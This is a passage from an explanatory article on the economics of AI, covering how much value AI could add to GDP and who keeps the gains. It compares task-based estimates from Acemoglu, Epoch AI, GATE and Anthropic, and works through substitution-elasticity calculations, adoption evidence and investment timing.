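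Token use was recently growing about tenfold a year, far above either threshold. Matsuoka doesn't expect that to last. He argues that published counts overstate demand, and that customers began trying to use fewer tokens in the second quarter of 2026. His condition also requires developers to keep charging high prices for their best models. He gives a 25% probability to a crash in which cheap open-weight models pull prices down and recent investments lose much of their value. He considers equipment due for delivery in 2028 and 2029 most at risk, and companies are making their final investment decisions on it now.

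## How much value AI could add to the economy

If the largest cloud companies keep building at their 2026 pace, end users will have to spend about $2 trillion a year on AI, or about 2% of the world's annual output of just over $100 trillion. Economists' estimates of what AI could add range from less than 1% in total over ten years to growth of more than 20% a year. Most of these economists use the same kind of model, so they disagree mainly about how much of the world's work AI will do and whether the remaining work will limit growth.

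### Output as a set of tasks

A task-based model treats an economy's output as the combined result of many tasks. AI raises the output of only some of them. The total gain depends on the share of tasks AI affects, how much it raises their output, and how easily the economy can substitute one task for another.

Suppose half of a software company's work is engineering and half is sales, and AI doubles the amount of engineering. If the two kinds of work could replace each other perfectly, the company's output would rise by 50%. If every product needed fixed amounts of both, output wouldn't rise, because nobody would be available to sell the extra software.

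Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero when tasks can't replace each other at all, and tasks hold each other back more strongly the further it falls below 1. If AI multiplies output by m on a share s of equally important tasks, the combined output of all labour grows by this factor:

[s × m^ρ + (1 − s)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

When σ is 1, the factor is m^s. When σ is 0.5, doubling engineering raises the software company's output by 33%. Even unlimited engineering couldn't more than double its output, because sales would still limit it.

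Matthew Barnett, in an analysis for Epoch AI, compares two historical cases. Farming was once most of the economy, but machines made food so abundant that farming now accounts for only 1% to 2% of American output. British textile production also became far more efficient during the Industrial Revolution, but the industry's share of the economy grew. σ was below 1 for farming and above 1 for textiles.

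When σ is below 1, the work that machines can't do takes up a growing share of spending, which economists call the Baumol effect. Rising incomes can add to this if people spend the extra money on services that are hard to automate. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the two effects together reduced US growth by about a quarter between 1948 and 2014.

### The calculation in *AI in 2030*

Owen's middle case assumes that AI doubles output on half the tasks people can do remotely. Barnett had GPT-4o classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and it labelled 34% as remote, so AI affects 17% of all tasks in this case. Owen estimates that GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year, would rise by 6% to 10%, although a chart caption gives 7% to 10%.

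He doesn't state the elasticities he used. The results are consistent with values of 0.5 and 4, if labour accounts for two-thirds of output and the amount of capital (buildings, machines and other equipment) stays the same. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and the calculation is:

labour output = 1 / (0.17 × ½ + 0.83) = 1.093

GDP = 1.093^(2/3) = 1.061

GDP rises by 6.1%. The table shows the result for other elasticities and for a case in which AI multiplies output on the same tasks by 100.

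| Elasticity of substitution | GDP gain if output doubles on 17% of tasks | GDP gain if output rises 100-fold on 17% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 6.1% | 13% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 69% |
| 4 | 10.2% | about 410% |
| Perfect substitutes | 11.0% | about 580% |

The effect of AI on GDP depends moderately on how easily one task can substitute for another when AI only doubles a task's output. When AI can do a task almost without limit, GDP rises by a few percent if substitution is hard and several-fold if it is easy.

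The same assumptions reproduce Owen's smaller cases. Doubling output on a tenth of remote tasks adds 1% to 2% to GDP, and a 10% improvement on half of remote tasks adds about 1%. In the US, 1% to 2% of GDP is $300 billion to $600 billion a year, so the first gain is worth the trillions of dollars Owen gives only if it is counted worldwide or over several years. Applying the US share of remote tasks to the whole world also overstates the gain, because poorer countries have fewer remote jobs.

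Counting every task equally understates remote work's share of the economy by value. An earlier study found that the 37% of American jobs that can be done entirely from home paid 46% of all wages. If remote work were 46% of the total by value, doubling half of it at σ = 0.5 would raise GDP by 8.5%.

The evidence on σ is weak. Barnett argues for a high value because US GDP fell only 9.2% in early 2020, when about a third of workers moved their work home. But most of them did the same work from home, so this is little help in judging whether more remote work can make up for a shortage of in-person work. He also uses 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other. Most were between 1 and 3, and correcting for journals' preference for certain results raises the likely value to about 4. His pessimistic value of 0.5 comes from studies of food and other goods.

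Barnett estimates that if AI did all remote work, US GDP would roughly double even at σ = 0.5, and would grow more than tenfold at σ = 10, which he considers more realistic. In the formula at σ = 0.5, unlimited remote work raises output by 52%, and moving half of the displaced workers into other jobs raises it by a further 26%, for a total gain of 91%. His calculation has no separate term for capital. If capital stayed fixed, as in the table, the gain would be only 54%.

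There may also be too few chips for automation on this scale. Owen calculates that the world would need about 250 million H100-equivalents to run one around the clock for each full-time remote worker. On his trend, it would have 600 million by 2030. If spending on chips stopped growing after 2026, it would have about 225 million, and helping with even half of remote work would take more than half of them.

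### Three estimates and why they differ

| | Acemoglu | Epoch AI's middle case | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | about 5% | 17% | eventually all |
| Gain on those tasks | costs fall by about 14% | output doubles | AI workers multiply as chips do |
| Elasticity | about 0.5 | a range | about 0.6 |
| Result | 0.66% higher productivity after ten years | GDP 6% to 10% higher, with no date | growth above 20% a year |

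The lowest estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu first published in 2024. It uses Hulten's theorem, under which the gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them. Acemoglu estimates that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and that companies can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Savings of 14.4% on these tasks would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by 0.66%. He considers even this too high, because early studies of AI covered tasks that are easy to learn. GDP would rise somewhat more, though by less than 2%, because companies would also invest more.

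Putting Epoch AI's numbers into Acemoglu's formula gives nearly Epoch AI's answer. If the same workforce produces twice as much, labour costs per unit halve, which cuts total costs per unit by a third. Multiplying a third by the 17% share of tasks gives 5.7%. Epoch AI's numbers include 3.7 times as many tasks as Acemoglu's and 2.3 times the saving on each, which together explain the whole difference.

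*GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, calculates how much an economy would invest in chips and research. In the model, AI can do more tasks as training compute grows and algorithms improve. Chips not used for training run "digital workers" that do those tasks. Their work raises output, part of which pays for more chips.

The default value of ρ is −0.65, close to what Acemoglu's elasticity implies, so easier substitution doesn't explain the faster growth. The difference is that automation never stops at a fixed share of tasks. Suppose AI can do a share f of all tasks, digital workers are unlimited, and people move to the remaining tasks. The most that labour output can grow is then:

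(1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

The limit is about 2.5-fold at 30% automation, 5.8-fold at 50% and 350-fold at 90%. It disappears as automation approaches 100%. Human labour is scarce because populations grow slowly, but once AI can do every task, the economy can add labour by producing more chips.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) simulates a world economy that grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. In the model, the best investment in AI for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho doubt these numbers and call the model's forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The best investment falls to 15% of output when the model includes uncertainty about how far automation can go and assumes that developers don't capture all the benefits of their research. With those changes, and if displaced workers can't switch tasks, growth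 is still 12% a year at 40% automation.

GATE assumes that enough compute will eventually automate every task, including physical work, and ignores the cost of building robots and the time companies need to adopt new technology. These simplifications raise its estimates of AI's economic value, but it also leaves out progress in other technologies and AI's contribution to research outside AI development, which would raise them further if included. In *GATE* (2025), the article announcing the model, Epoch AI calls an immediate investment of 20% of world output unrealistic and advises against reading the results as precise predictions. The model is best used to show what follows if full automation is possible, since it assumes that possibility, which Acemoglu would dispute.

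AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* similarly explains the gap between Acemoglu and the economist Anton Korinek, whose scenarios include growth of 18% a year. They disagree about whether AI will learn the complex, context-dependent work that accounts for most economic value.

More recent estimates fall between these positions. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), produced for Anthropic, models three possible paths to 2030. Axios summarizes the main results in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

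| Scenario for 2030 | Share of tasks AI does | Extra GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% | little change |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | nearly a third | 32% | nearly 12% |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* estimates that each percentage point of tasks done with AI adds about 0.4% to GDP in its modest scenario and about 1% in its extreme scenario, where AI mostly replaces workers instead of assisting them. In its substantial scenario, AI could do half of all knowledge work, but companies still do most of that work without it. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, but its modest scenario is not far from the estimates of more cautious economists. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7%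 by 2075.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 47% chance that AI would make moderate progress by 2030, including semi-autonomous research laboratories, and a 14% chance of exceptionally rapid progress.

### What happens when people use AI at work

Software development offers the best evidence, because developers adopted AI early and their work leaves records. Randomised trials of GitHub's Copilot, an early coding assistant, found productivity gains of 10% to 20%, according to Epoch AI. A gain of 10% on half of all remote tasks would add only about 1% to GDP.

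By contrast, a 2025 trial by METR found that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. The trial randomly allowed or forbade the tools on 246 tasks in open-source projects the developers knew well. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The trial was small and its tools are now well out of date, so it is weak evidence about the coding agents of 2026. But the developers' mistake is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

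Newer AI tools have increased the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. The task-based model predicts such a gap when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. At σ = 0.5, multiplying coding by 2.8 raises releases by 30% if coding is about 36% of the work. The rest would be deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing it. On those assumptions, even unlimited coding would raise releases by only 56% unless AI also improved the other work. The gap may instead have arisen because developers used AI for code that added little, and additional releases are valuable only if people use them.

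Adoption has spread well beyond software. A survey in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* found in August 2026 that one in five US workers had AI do work they once gave to a colleague or contractor. This is direct evidence that AI replaces some paid labour, but it doesn't show how much, because a worker who delegates one small task a month counts the same as one who delegates half the job.

Profits have lagged behind use. In McKinsey's 2025 survey of companies, 88% used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 39% reported any effect on operating profit, and most of those put it at less than 5% of profit. Companies often need years to reorganise their work around a new technology, so the small effect so far could precede either a small or a large eventual gain.

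National statistics are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that official figures understate US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the US. The gap could reach 2 percentage points by 2028. The missing income comes from selling chips to buyers who expect AI to be useful, so Nvidia would earn it even if AI never made those buyers' customers more productive.

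Revenue may be the most informative measure for now, because customers have to believe a product is worth its price. You and Bye point out that if the leading developers' revenue kept tripling each year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't expect this, but either growth will slow considerably or AI will change the whole economy. Tripling each year would test the lower estimates sooner. By spring 2029, OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined revenue of $2 trillion a year, about 2% of world output and more than Acemoglu expects AI to add in ten years.

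High AI revenue would show that AI was doing a lot of work, but not necessarily that the economy had grown. If a company replaces $50,000 of labour with $40,000 of AI and produces no more than before, the AI developer earns $40,000, but GDP rises only if the displaced worker does other useful work.

### Who keeps the gains

Investors earn a return on the part of AI's value that AI companies can charge for. Suppose a business pays an employee $100 for a task that AI can do for $1 of compute. A developer with no competitors could charge almost $100 and keep nearly all of the gain. If several developers offer equally good models, competition pushes the price towards $1 and the business keeps most of the gain instead. If the business's competitors use the same models, competition between them passes the gain on to their customers.

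In Epoch AI's middle case, AI would add roughly $6 trillion to $10 trillion a year if the result held worldwide. AI companies would have to capture 20% to 33% of that value to bring in $2.1 trillion a year. If they could capture only 10%, their revenue would be about $1 trillion at most, and many of the people who paid for the data centres would lose money even though AI had made the world several trillion dollars richer each year.

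On Acemoglu's assumptions, AI companies could barely earn enough revenue for the spending to pay off. A gain of 0.66% is worth about $0.7 trillion a year worldwide, a third of the revenue required. Replacing wages could bring in more, up to 4.6% of the world's $50 trillion wage bill, or $2.3 trillion. But to earn enough, AI companies would have to do all of that work themselves and charge over 90% of what employees cost, which would give customers little reason to switch.

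*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that cheap models will catch up with the leading ones. It compares a developer whose training spending grows 3.6-fold a year with one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, which together make each dollar 3.9 times as effective every year. The bigger spender's advantage in prediction error grows at first, then shrinks because additional compute reduces the error by less and less. On the paper's main assumptions, the gap peaks after a little over three years. With an older scaling law, it peaks after about ten.

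Data on real models partly support this. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens have closed much of the gap to the best models at any price. Comparisons of models of a fixed size are inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that their argument applies to models that learn through reinforcement learning, which can go beyond imitating human text.

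A small gap in prediction error can be worth a lot of money. Gundlach and colleagues find that the leader keeps its advantage for longer when a task needs many correct steps in a row. Customers have evidently been willing to pay for that advantage, since Anthropic kept a high gross margin in 2026 while much cheaper models were available.

Chip makers can also take a large share of the value. A developer that pays more than half its revenue to Nvidia or Broadcom, directly or through rent to a cloud company, may create a great deal of value and keep little of it. Some value, such as whatever ChatGPT's many free users gain from using it, never becomes anyone's revenue and is mostly missing from GDP as well.

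GATE doesn't resolve this, because a single imaginary planner makes all the model's decisions for the benefit of the whole population. The optional correction for uncaptured benefits applies to research on chips and algorithms, but the planner still counts everything that new chips produce as a benefit, even if their owner could charge for little of it. This probably helps explain why the correction by itself barely changes the model's investment in 2025. GATE's huge sums estimate what might be worth spending for society, and private investors could sensibly spend much less.

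### Investing before the value appears

Current revenue is too low to justify current spending, but investors are paying for what AI may earn later. The GATE model is an extreme case, in which the economy moves resources into chips and data centres years before AI produces much, because each year of delay postpones an enormous gain.

An investment in AI can be worthwhile for society but a bad bet for investors, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an extra $1 trillion of investment might bring full automation forward by one year, and a year of full automation is worth $50 trillion, the amount the world now pays its workers. Ignoring interest, the investment breaks even for society if it has a 2% chance of working. If investors keep only a tenth of the gain, they need a 20% chance. If automation is also ten years away and they want a 10% annual return, they need a 52% chance.

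AI investment has risen some way towards the optimal level in the model. In March 2025, Epoch AI described investment of 10% of world output as a 50-fold increase, which implies that spending was then about 0.2%. Spending of almost $1 trillion a year is close to 1% of world output. The increase shows that investors have become more confident, but they could be wrong.

Companies also have reasons to invest that don't depend on full automation. Data centres take years to build, so a company that waits for proof of demand will have nothing to sell when the demand arrives. Other companies invest to protect an existing business. Suppose a company expects to earn back only $75 billion of a $100 billion investment, but would lose $60 billion of profit from its current products if a competitor had better AI. It should invest, because the $25 billion loss is smaller than the $60 billion it would lose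 by staying out. If several large companies reason this way, all of them can be acting sensibly while the industry as a whole loses money.

Owen uses the web as an example of spending that came early. Investment in information technology reached hundreds of billions of dollars in 1999, and online sales grew to a similar level by about 2010, despite the stock market crash in between. He concludes that the benefits of AI could also arrive well after the spending. The comparison is less reassuring for investors, because at a 10% annual return, a dollar received in ten years is worth only 39 cents today. Most of the chips installed in 2026 will probably be obsolete by then too, so if AI takes as long as online shopping did, its benefits will come mainly from chips that nobody has bought yet.
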